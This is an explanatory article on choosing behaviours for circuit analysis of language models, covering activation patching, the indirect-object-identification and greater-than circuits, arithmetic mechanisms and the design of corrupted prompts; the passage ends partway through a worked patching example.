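# Choosing behaviours for circuit analysis: narrow, localised tasks and vague ones such as avoiding toxic text

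## What circuit analysis does and why it starts from one behaviour

Circuit analysis explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the few internal parts that produce it. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks. Engineers specify how a network learns, but training sets its millions or billions of parameters, and nobody writes down the algorithms that those parameters implement. Circuit analysts try to recover some of these algorithms. They mostly study transformers, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and usually start with a narrow behaviour that has a checkable answer, such as finishing a sentence with the right name.

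### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into the probability that each token comes next.

Between input and output, a transformer keeps one vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls these vectors the residual stream and treats them as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back, while the stream itself does no processing.

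Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head forms a query and compares it with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The resulting weights, called the attention pattern, determine how much the head takes from each position. Separate matrices determine what it takes and how it writes the result. The MLP block applies a nonlinear function to the contents of the residual stream at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), associates MLP blocks with transforming features and retrieving facts.

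Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding of the input tokens, $h'_k$ is the stream just after the attention heads of layer $k$ have added their output to it, and each $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ term is a sum over the heads in that layer. A final matrix maps the last vector to logits. Because each component's output is added to the stream, an analyst can calculate how much a single head contributed directly to a single word's logit.

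The sum also makes it natural to draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds a later component's input. Since the stream retains what earlier layers wrote, a head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 9 directly. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this work, has 12 layers of 12 heads and about 124 million parameters. Even when each node is a whole head or MLP block, its graph has tens of thousands of edges.

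### Circuits and the experiments that find them

A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, a set of components and connections responsible for some behaviour. A small, well-known circuit completes "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". One head records at each token what the previous token was. A later head, called an induction head, uses that record to find what followed "Durs" earlier and copies it.

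To find out which components matter, analysts use a standard intervention called activation patching, which replaces a component's activation (its output on a given input) with its activation on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. An analyst runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing the output of one MLP block with the saved version. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that block carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The two prompts have the same language and grammar, so the patch doesn't change those. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead identify the components that process the prompt's language.

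Ablation needs no second prompt. The analyst sets a component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and checks whether the model still answers, say, "Rome". This test is less precise, because the answer may get worse if the component matters for anything about the prompt, even that it is in English.

Both experiments need a metric, usually the logit difference, which is the logit of the right token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one (here "Rome" minus "Paris"). A component that raises the logits of all city names equally does not change this difference. If the difference is $d$, the right token is $e^d$ times as probable as the wrong one.

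Analysts test a candidate circuit for sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency, which many papers call faithfulness, is how well the circuit reproduces the behaviour when everything else is ablated. Necessity is how much the behaviour degrades when only the circuit is ablated. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give an unusually clear example in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In one model, 12 nodes and 9 edges were enough to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For their tasks in general, mean-ablating everything except the circuit preserved performance, and removing only the circuit badly damaged it.

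A component is often sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or the reverse. Suppose two heads each copy the right name to the output and either one is enough. Each head is then sufficient but not necessary, and an analyst who ablates them one at a time will conclude that neither does anything. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to an OR gate. With an AND gate, where the output needs both heads, restoring one head on a corrupted prompt has no effect, while breaking either one on a clean prompt changes the output.

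### The usual workflow

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps that several successful circuit studies had in common. One example is Hanna, Liu and Variengien's study of how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17.

The researcher first chooses a behaviour, a dataset of prompts that bring it out, and a metric. For the war sentences, the metric is the probability of endings above the starting year minus the probability of the rest. A matched set of corrupted prompts contains nothing that should make one two-digit ending more likely than another.

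The second step is to choose the components. The researcher may use whole heads and MLP blocks or single neurons, and may or may not treat each token position separately. The third step is to patch many times. Working backwards from the output, the researcher swaps in activations from the corrupted prompts and discards every connection whose replacement hardly changes the metric. The remaining connections form the circuit. In practice, researchers repeat these steps several times with slightly different prompts or finer units, and then still have to work out what each remaining part does. For the war sentences, Hanna and co-workers found early components that respond to the "17" and later ones that raise the scores of larger numbers.

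Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with an algorithm called ACDC. It takes each edge in turn, feeds it the corrupted activation, and measures how far the model's output distribution moves from the original. If this increases the distance by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. On the war sentences it kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had already found all 68. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a newer software package, combines the discovery, evaluation and use of circuits for models with several billion parameters. Users of such tools still have to supply the behaviour and the prompts.

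### Why one behaviour at a time

Ideally, researchers would explain the whole model, and they have tried to do this for very small ones. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, at a time when GPT-3 had 96 layers. Others reverse-engineered tiny transformers trained only on modular arithmetic, and could account for their behaviour on every input in the training distribution. Conmy and colleagues judged a complete account intractable for language models, whose training data is a large sample of everything people write rather than examples of a single task. A fixed set of similar prompts makes the problem manageable, because most of what the model can do is either unused or constant across them.

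They also preferred a clearly defined behaviour because a vague one is likely to yield a mix of several circuits, which is harder to interpret. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, have since demonstrated this problem with two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, handles in different ways. One was addition, and the other was entity binding, where the prompt states which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. On a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches the model with the circuit ablated, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box prompts and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. They then mixed the two datasets half and half and ran the usual procedure. It returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, as good as or better than the circuits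 found separately. The scores alone are not enough to tell that this circuit combines two mechanisms. As Rai and colleagues put it, a task is a human concept that becomes definite only through its dataset, so a loosely conceived task can produce a circuit that looks good but explains very little.

Analysts can avoid defining a task by tracing how the model reached its output on one particular prompt. Barez and colleagues distinguish these single-query circuits from circuits for a capability, which analysts find from a whole dataset. A single-query circuit does not by itself show that the model handles other prompts the same way. Studying one task at a time remains the norm for claims about a behaviour. Even Gao and colleagues, who built their models to be easy to interpret, studied them through 20 hand-made tasks with two possible answers each.

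### Indirect object identification

The best-known example, and the one that recurs most often in the literature, comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They asked how GPT-2 small completes sentences like this one:

"When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task goes by the name of indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues chose it because it is a real piece of language use and because a short algorithm solves it:

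1. Find the names that have appeared so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Drop any name that appears twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They generated prompts from 15 templates, filling in first names, places and objects that are each one token long. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, and on a single prompt a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". For the comparison, they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the repeated name, so there is no obvious answer.

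Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, a variant of activation patching that changes what one component sends to a chosen target without changing its other effects. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits. Three of them, which they called name movers, attend strongly to "Mary" from the final word and copy what they attend to. When the researchers simulated these heads attending to a name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

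But why do the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John"? Patching the inputs to their queries turned up four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer them away from the subject. The signal these four heads send has two parts, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and position matters more. Going back another step led to heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

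| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repeat, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the final word and turn the name movers away from "John" |
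| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push down the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

The circuit makes up 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position in the model, counting each head only at the positions where it plays its part. Keeping only those pairs retains 87% of the logit difference. The 1.1% covers only attention, because Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running throughout. When they knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The circuit therefore explains in detail how information about the names travels between positions, but leaves part of the computation unexplained. It also describes only one network. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Same behavior, different mechanism* that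 GPT-2 small needs three heads to carry the answer, while five similarly accurate models of the same design need two.

Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, called backup heads, made up for most of the loss. They picked out the eight backup heads with the largest effect. Four of these closely resemble name movers, and the other four behave in various ways. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, had made the model able to tolerate damage.

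Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different account. They turned a signal down by degrees, rather than simply deleting it, and measured how later heads responded. Of the ten IOI heads that their intervention could reach, seven responded roughly in proportion, and all seven moved against the signal. On this view, the backup heads already counteract the name movers' signal in the intact model and stop when it is removed, rather than becoming active only after a failure. On either account, ablating a component can make it look less important than it is.

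Circuit analysis worked on IOI, but it took a good deal of effort, even though IOI is about as tidy a behaviour as ordinary language offers, because its rule fits in one sentence and the right answer is a single token. "Does not write toxic text" has no such simple rule and no single correct token. Most behaviours that people care about lie somewhere between the two. Because the workflow starts from a behaviour that has already been chosen, the researcher has to judge which behaviours are suitable before running the first patch.

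## Properties that make a behaviour a good candidate

Several research groups have published the criteria they use to choose behaviours for circuit analysis. These criteria overlap a good deal, and a researcher can judge most of them from prompts and outputs alone.

### Published criteria

In 2022 Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the IOI study, asked the public to suggest more behaviours of GPT-2 small to study. It required that the behaviour come up in the model's training text, ideally in a form that a regular expression (a search pattern for text) can find. A simple rule should also give the answer, ideally one that fits in a Python function, and GPT-2 small should be able to perform the behaviour.

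Completing acronyms meets all three requirements. Given "In a statement released by the Big Government Agency (", the model continues with "BGA". A search for capitalised words before an opening bracket finds such cases, and the rule is to join the first letters of those words. Indirect object identification (IOI) fits less well because it is harder to write a search that finds exactly the right sentences. Redwood allowed the rule to have exceptions and only required the model to give the expected answer a high enough probability, even if it sometimes ranked another token first.

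The behaviour should be one that occurs in the training text, because otherwise it may be a side effect of something else the model learned. Alexandre Variengien, who worked on the IOI study, gives an example in teaching material he wrote at Redwood Research. An older OpenAI model, text-ada-001, continues "This&is&a&sentence&" by repeating "&is&a&sentence&". Variengien doubts that this imitates anything in internet text. More likely, the prompt is so unusual that the model falls back on repetition, which is useful in general. Someone trying to explain how the model handles ampersands would then be studying a side effect of that repetition.

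The behaviour should also follow a rule that can be written as code. Researchers can use the code to label any number of prompts with the right answer, and the rule suggests which steps to look for inside the model. The model must be able to do the task, because otherwise there is no successful computation to find. For this reason, Rai and colleagues test each model only on tasks where its accuracy is reasonable.

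Neel Nanda gives newcomers similar advice and adds that the answer should be a single token, so that one pass through the model produces all of it. The task should have a natural right answer and a natural wrong one, because the logit difference compares two answers. The pattern should also be common in the training data, because training is then more likely to devote parameters to it. He also recommends trying to break the behaviour with varied prompts before looking inside the model, and starting with the smallest model that can do the task.

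A model that never fails also has a drawback, because there are no failures to compare with its successes. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses IOI partly because GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong. The model scored 79.7% in that paper's run. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%, but they counted only how often "Mary" outscores "John", which may partly explain the difference.

The most recent list is Bau Lab's *Finding a Good Research Question*, a guide from David Bau's 2026 interpretability course. It recommends first checking that prompts can reliably bring out the behaviour in a leading model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, then finding the smallest open model that reproduces it. The next step is to spend a few hours patching, probing and reading attention patterns to look for "signs of life", meaning some internal structure related to the behaviour. If none turns up,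 the tools or the hypotheses may be wrong, or current methods may be unable to interpret the behaviour. According to the guide, many projects fail at this point because the model's internals look like noise even though it plainly shows the behaviour.

Unlike everything on the older lists, this last check concerns the mechanism rather than the task. The guide also recommends novelty, so it advises against subject-verb agreement and sentiment, which it describes as good first targets that researchers have since explored many times.

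### Why a model would learn a simple rule

Redwood's requirements assume that if a simple rule exists, the model may well have learned it. Variengien offers what he calls a toy model to help guess when that happens.

Training reduces a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Suppose the training text consists of many separate patterns to imitate, such as "a closing quotation mark follows an opening one". For each pattern there is a trade-off between how well the model imitates it and how much of its limited capacity that takes. In symbols, training would then minimise

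$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(c_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i c_i \le C$$

where $p_i$ is how often pattern $i$ occurs, $c_i$ is the complexity the model spends on it, $L_i(c_i)$ is the lowest loss it can reach on that pattern for that price, and $C$ is the total budget. If one pattern is ten times as common as another, the same improvement on it lowers the total loss ten times as much. This is why frequency matters.

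The shape of $L_i$ matters as well, and Variengien describes three shapes:

- **A step.** To predict "Obama" after "Barack", the model either has the association or lacks it. Once it has it, further refinements, such as spotting the contexts that call for "Barack Hussein Obama II", cost a lot of capacity and gain very little.
- **A long slope.** Choosing between "is" and "was" depends on fuzzy matters such as the likely tense of the sentence. A model can begin with statistics about pairs of words and add ever more elaborate heuristics, each helping a little. At the far and unrealistic end, it would simulate the people who write such sentences.
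- **A drop at moderate complexity.** In IOI the answer is already in the prompt, so a short algorithm does far better than memorised statistics.

A good candidate has a curve with such a drop, and the pattern's frequency and the model's size and architecture place the model at that point. Variengien argues that an algorithm is much easier to read from a model's internals than a set of statistical heuristics. A smaller model may not have learned the algorithm, and a larger one has spare capacity for refinements, which would be another reason to prefer the smallest model that works.

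He also lists what the account leaves out. Nobody has a good definition of "complexity" here or can draw the curves in practice. Patterns interact, so a model may apply the rule it learned for a common pattern to a rarer one that resembles it. Training also doesn't allocate capacity perfectly.

The rule a model uses to imitate a pattern in text can differ from the pattern itself. In indirect object identification (IOI), the pattern is that a plausible recipient comes next, but GPT-2 small's rule is roughly to pick the name that has appeared only once. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the recipient a second time, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence. "Identifies the recipient" is therefore not quite an accurate description of the model's behaviour.

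### Five behaviours scored

The table applies the criteria to five behaviours. The entries for GPT-2 small are based on published work where it exists, and all other entries are judgements.

| Behaviour | Can a search find it in text? | Is there a simple rule? | One token, two natural answers? | Does GPT-2 small do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms: "Big Government Agency (" → "BGA" | Yes | Yes, join the first letters | Partly: the answer can take several tokens, and no one wrong answer stands out | Yes |
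| Subject-verb agreement: "The keys to the cabinet" → "are" | Partly: finding the subject takes a parser | Yes, once the subject is known | Yes, "are" and "is" | Yes |
| Greater-than: "from 1517 to 15" → above 17 | Yes | Yes, compare two numbers | Partly: one token, but many right answers | Yes |
| Tense: "is" or "was" | The words yes, the reason for the choice no | No | Yes | To some degree, like any language model |
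| Sentiment: is a review positive or negative? | No | No | Only if the prompt forces a choice of two words | Depends on the prompt |

Tense meets every criterion in the table except having a simple rule. The answer is one token with two natural options, which suits a logit difference, and the words are very common in the training data. A researcher who looked only for convenient measurements would choose it and then, on Variengien's account, find many small heuristics. Acronyms follow a simple rule but take more work to score. The missing rule is the worse problem, because there are ways around awkward scoring. In the greater-than study, for example, Hanna and co-workers added up the probabilities of all the correct endings.

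The criteria aren't strict requirements. Sentiment has no rule that anyone could write as a Python function, but Bau Lab includes it among the good first targets.

### The argument from discrete steps

Wang and colleagues gave a further reason for choosing algorithmic tasks like IOI, which concerns the inside of the model. Their argument has three premises:

1. An algorithmic task requires discrete steps.
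2. A model that computes discrete steps is likely to have discrete components for them.
3. A single algorithm is likely to mean a single circuit. A vaguer behaviour is more likely to come from an ensemble of circuits, each responsible for part of the prompts.

They presented this as a tendency and had doubts about their own case. They could not explain why the logit difference varied so much between IOI prompts, with a standard deviation of about 40%, but suspected that the model used subtly different circuits for different sentence templates. Later work makes it possible to test each premise.

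**Discrete steps.** Researchers found the steps of the IOI rule inside the model, where some heads detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining one. The evidence for addition is weaker. Adding 27 and 46 by hand involves carrying a 1 from 7 + 6 to the tens column. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a search for this carry inside models. The test swaps activations between two sums and checks whether the answer changes as it would if only the carry had changed. When one sum in each pair had a carry and the other did not, the carry seemed to be represented at the last token in the middle layers. But in those pairs the tens digit of the answer changed whenever the carry did, so the swap may have transferred the tens digit instead of the carry. When the pairs were random, the search failed completely.

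Information about carries is present somewhere in the model. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), probes (simple classifiers trained to read a fact from a model's activations) detected carries in three-digit sums with nearly 100% accuracy by layer 19. Probes for the answer itself also reached nearly 100% at that layer, so the carry may be readable there only because the answer is. A failed search can't prove that a step is missing, but the fact that people solve a task in certain steps is weak evidence that a model does.

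**Discrete components.** *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. Three of the tasks, addition, Boolean logic and IOI, have precise rules. When circuits were made up of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, most of the same components recurred across prompts within a task, but they also recurred across tasks. With one of the two extraction methods, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For Boolean logic, removing the circuit did little more damage than removing a random set of similar components.

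Circuits made of single neurons were far more specific to their tasks, but hardly any neurons recurred across a task's prompts. A precise rule for a task therefore does not guarantee a set of components that is both the same across prompts and specific to that task, at least with these units.

The number of steps in the rule also doesn't seem to determine a circuit's size. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced how attention heads pass signals to one another on individual prompts. In GPT-2 small, the average trace had 85 nodes for IOI and 45 for greater-than, but only 27 for choosing a gendered pronoun, a task that relies on memorised associations. The comparison is rough because the method doesn't follow what happens upstream of an MLP block, and memorised associations may well be stored there.

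**A single circuit.** Wang and colleagues were right to suspect that their own task, IOI, might not use a single circuit. Franco and colleagues grouped the traces for IOI prompts by similarity and found two clusters in GPT-2 small, split by the order of the names. If the recipient comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and a name mover uses that mark to find her name. If the recipient comes first, the same name mover relies on more general cues about sentence structure, because that mark doesn't help. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the traces clustered by the wording of the template instead. The descriptions of these signals are only suggestive, because a language model wrote them.

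Differences in circuit structure don't always reflect different mechanisms, though. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one copying task, in which the model sees "A B C D … A B C" and must produce "D". They varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits looked specialised, with larger ones for rare tokens, but each worked about as well on the other tokens as on those it was extracted from. Even repeated runs on the same kind of tokens returned different circuits. Their tests can detect real differences, as they did in small models that used two separate rules.

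A better test is therefore whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. Rai and colleagues ran it on 136 pairs of task variants, for example sentences in the active and the passive voice:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding (which object is in which box) | 28 | 70 | 3 |

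One-way transfer is ambiguous because one mechanism may contain the other. The seven pairs in the last column are the clearest evidence that a model handles two versions of one task differently. Four of those pairs come from IOI. Copying, which has the simplest rule of the four tasks, transferred every time.

On this evidence, the premise of a single circuit holds for the simplest rules but becomes unreliable once ordinary language is involved. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) suggests this is because a behaviour in natural language can mix cues from particular words, syntax and several hidden subskills, and the task doesn't specify what the basic pieces are. Models can split up artificial tasks too. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer model only on addition and found that it used different algorithms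 for different digit positions.

### A clear task and a localised mechanism are separate properties

The argument from discrete steps moves from a fact about the task to a conclusion about the model. A task is clearly defined if anyone can tell which prompts belong to it and which answers are right. A mechanism is localised if a small share of the model's components, of some stated kind, does most of the work. All four combinations are possible:

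| | Localised mechanism | Distributed or untidy mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear task** | Copying a repeated sequence | Arithmetic, on one leading account |
| **Vague task** | Refusing harmful requests, a broad behaviour with a compact internal signal | Choosing "is" or "was", if Variengien's guess is right |

The lists of criteria mostly select for behaviours in the top row. They can't show in advance which column a behaviour belongs in, so the search for signs of life is a separate check. They also make the top left cell look more typical than it is, because researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to study, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out.

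### Arithmetic: a clear task with a disputed mechanism

Few tasks are as clearly defined as arithmetic. Every prompt has one right answer, a computer can generate any number of prompts, and many models treat a number below 1,000 as a single token. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism that four models, chiefly Llama3-8B, use to do arithmetic. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" with all four basic operations, and kept only those that the model answered correctly.

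The circuit contained most of the MLP blocks and a few attention heads, which carry the numbers and the operator to the final position. Its faithfulness was 0.96 out of 1. Nikankin and colleagues then examined individual neurons in the 16 middle and late layers. For a given operation, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the right answers.

Nikankin and colleagues described the neurons important for arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", which did not look like the steps of an algorithm. One neuron fired on subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when an operand was even or fell within some range. Each neuron raised the right answer's score only slightly, but many of them together made it the highest. The researchers could assign 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

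The researchers tested the idea by switching off all the neurons of one heuristic type. On prompts where that heuristic applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and the drop was usually smaller on other prompts. This fits a mechanism in which many rules overlap and no single one is essential. However, the researchers defined the heuristic types themselves, which they acknowledge may have introduced bias.

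This is localised when measured by share of neurons, but not by share of MLP blocks. Each operation still involves about 3,200 neurons, with no ordered procedure to describe, so the small percentage of neurons doesn't lead to the sort of explanation that IOI allowed.

Later studies have found more order. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three models, two of them the same as Nikankin's, on sums of numbers up to 99. They found that the models represent a number $a$ approximately as

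$$h_a \approx M\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100, where $M$ is a fitted matrix. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like the hand of a clock. On the circle of period 10, 17 sits at seven tenths of a turn and 26 at six tenths. Adding the turns gives thirteen tenths, the same position as three tenths, and 17 + 26 does end in 3. The last digit comes out right without any carrying.

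In GPT-J, the model Kantamneni and Tegmark studied most closely, about 1% of the neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. When they replaced the inputs of those neurons with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. They could not isolate the operation that combines the two numbers, and they allow that the clock may be one of several methods the model uses. The heuristic and clock accounts overlap, since a neuron that responds to even numbers can be described as either a heuristic or a wave of period 2. They differ on whether the neurons are parts of a single algorithm.

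In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) grouped the neurons involved in addition by digit. They ran a model on 347 + 231 (= 578) and replaced the activations of the neurons tied to the units digit with those from 261 + 512 (= 773). The answer became 573, with only the last digit changed. In Llama 3 8B, the swap produced the intended change in 51% of additions for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The work divides neatly by digit but isn't localised, because on average about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of the digit groups. The main experiments also left out sums with a carry, where the digits depend on one another.

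*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports the most compact result so far. It studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The addition relies on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP block, and the model uses the same neurons for plain sums and for days of the week. These neurons fall into groups, each of which computes the sum on a circle with a different period.

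In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, its own account of this work, the research company Goodfire describes an experiment in which turning the circles to a different sum changed the month the model named. The researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to get this effect, and they call their story compelling but incomplete. The 28 neurons also only compute the sum, while other parts of the model read the question and turn 14 into a month.

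The newer evidence makes addition look somewhat more localised, but a shared addition module doesn't explain the subtraction, multiplication and division that Nikankin and colleagues also studied. Researchers haven't disagreed about what the task is or which answers are right. Their estimates of how much of the model it takes range from 28 neurons in one layer to more than half the neurons in many layers, depending on which part of the computation they looked at and how they decided that a neuron belonged to it.

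## Writing the behaviour down as prompts, a comparison and a score

A researcher who has picked a promising behaviour still has to turn it into a task by choosing a set of prompts, a comparison for each prompt, and a score. Each of these choices affects which components seem to matter, and a poor choice can hide components that do matter.

### The greater-than task

The sentence about a war that began in 1517 comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* They wanted to know how GPT-2 small handles mathematics, which it is not very good at. They narrowed this broad question to a single template, "The <noun> lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX". After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible ending.

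Hanna and his co-authors filled the template with 120 nouns for things that can last, centuries from 11 to 17, and starting years from 02 to 98. Some of these limits come from GPT-2's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. It splits most years into two halves but keeps common ones, such as 1700, whole. The token "00" therefore never follows "17" in ordinary text, and a prompt that needs this ending would test something the model had no reason to learn. They left out all such years and made sure that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong ending.

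With dozens of right endings, a logit difference between two tokens would not capture the behaviour. Their main score is the probability difference:

$$\sum_{y>YY} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y\le YY} p_y$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit ending $y$, and $YY$ is the starting year. The score runs from −1 to 1. A model that always answered "99" would get a perfect score without using the starting year, so the paper adds a second score, the cutoff sharpness $p_{YY+1}-p_{YY-1}$. For a war that began in 1732, this is the probability of "33" minus the probability of "31", and a model that always answers "99" scores zero.

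The comparison prompt changes the last two digits of the starting year to 01 and leaves everything else alone. After "from the year 1701 to the year 17", every ending from 02 upwards is valid. A component that receives this prompt will make more likely endings such as "15", which are impossible for a war that began in 1732, and the score will fall. The swap is slightly imperfect because the heads that read the starting year attend to it less when it ends in 01, so the comparison changes how strongly they attend to the year as well as what they read from it.

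Before looking inside the model, Hanna and colleagues ran it on 10,000 examples. The probability difference averaged 0.817, with a standard deviation of 0.193. If all the probability went to two-digit endings, about 91% of it was on valid years. They then found a circuit and fed the 01 prompts to the rest of the model, which gave a probability difference of 0.727. When they instead fed the 01 prompts only to the circuit, the difference fell to −0.366, so the model put more probability on invalid years than on valid ones.

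### What a corrupted prompt should change and keep

Patching reveals only the components that respond to the difference between two prompts. A corrupted prompt should therefore change the fact the researcher wants to trace by enough to change the answer, while keeping the grammar, length and subject matter the same.

Even a short sentence allows several comparisons. Heimersheim and Nanda list some for indirect object identification (IOI), starting from a sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone:

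| Names in the corrupted prompt | What is different | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is now John, who comes first | Who the recipient is and where the name stands |
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is now John, but the recipient still comes second | Who the recipient is, but not where the name stands |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | The names are new, but the pattern is the same | Where the model represents the names |
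| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | What depends on the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | The names are new and none occurs twice | All the relevant components |

They advise using small changes while exploring, because these narrow down what each component does. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

The first row is a common choice, but TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library used in this work, points out that this comparison won't detect the parts of the model that recognise "John" and "Mary" as names, or that work out that a person should come next. The model uses those parts equally on both prompts. A circuit found this way explains how the model chooses between two names, but not why it produces a name at all.

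In this sense the comparison is part of the task's definition, and *MIB* specifies it for every prompt in the benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, for example, it changes the order of the answers or the letters that label them, so that a different letter becomes correct.

Some researchers avoid writing a second prompt by adding random noise to the token embeddings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared this with replacing words in the prompt and found that the two methods gave inconsistent sets of IOI heads. Noise can also be too weak to corrupt the run. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the model can still recover the right answer when the noise is slightly below the level used in the original work. Automated circuit searches are also sensitive to the comparison set.

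### A patching calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and in the corrupted prompt Mary gives the bag instead. The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt four times, each time replacing the output of one head with its output on the clean prompt.

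| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Difference | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18 | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 15 | 18 | −3 | 0 |
| Corrupted, head A patched | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Corrupted, head B patched | 17 | 20 | −3 | 0 |
| Corrupted, head C patched | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Corrupted, head D patched | 15 | 19.5 | −4.5 | −0.25 |

The last column expresses each result as a share of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs:

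$$\text{share restored} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

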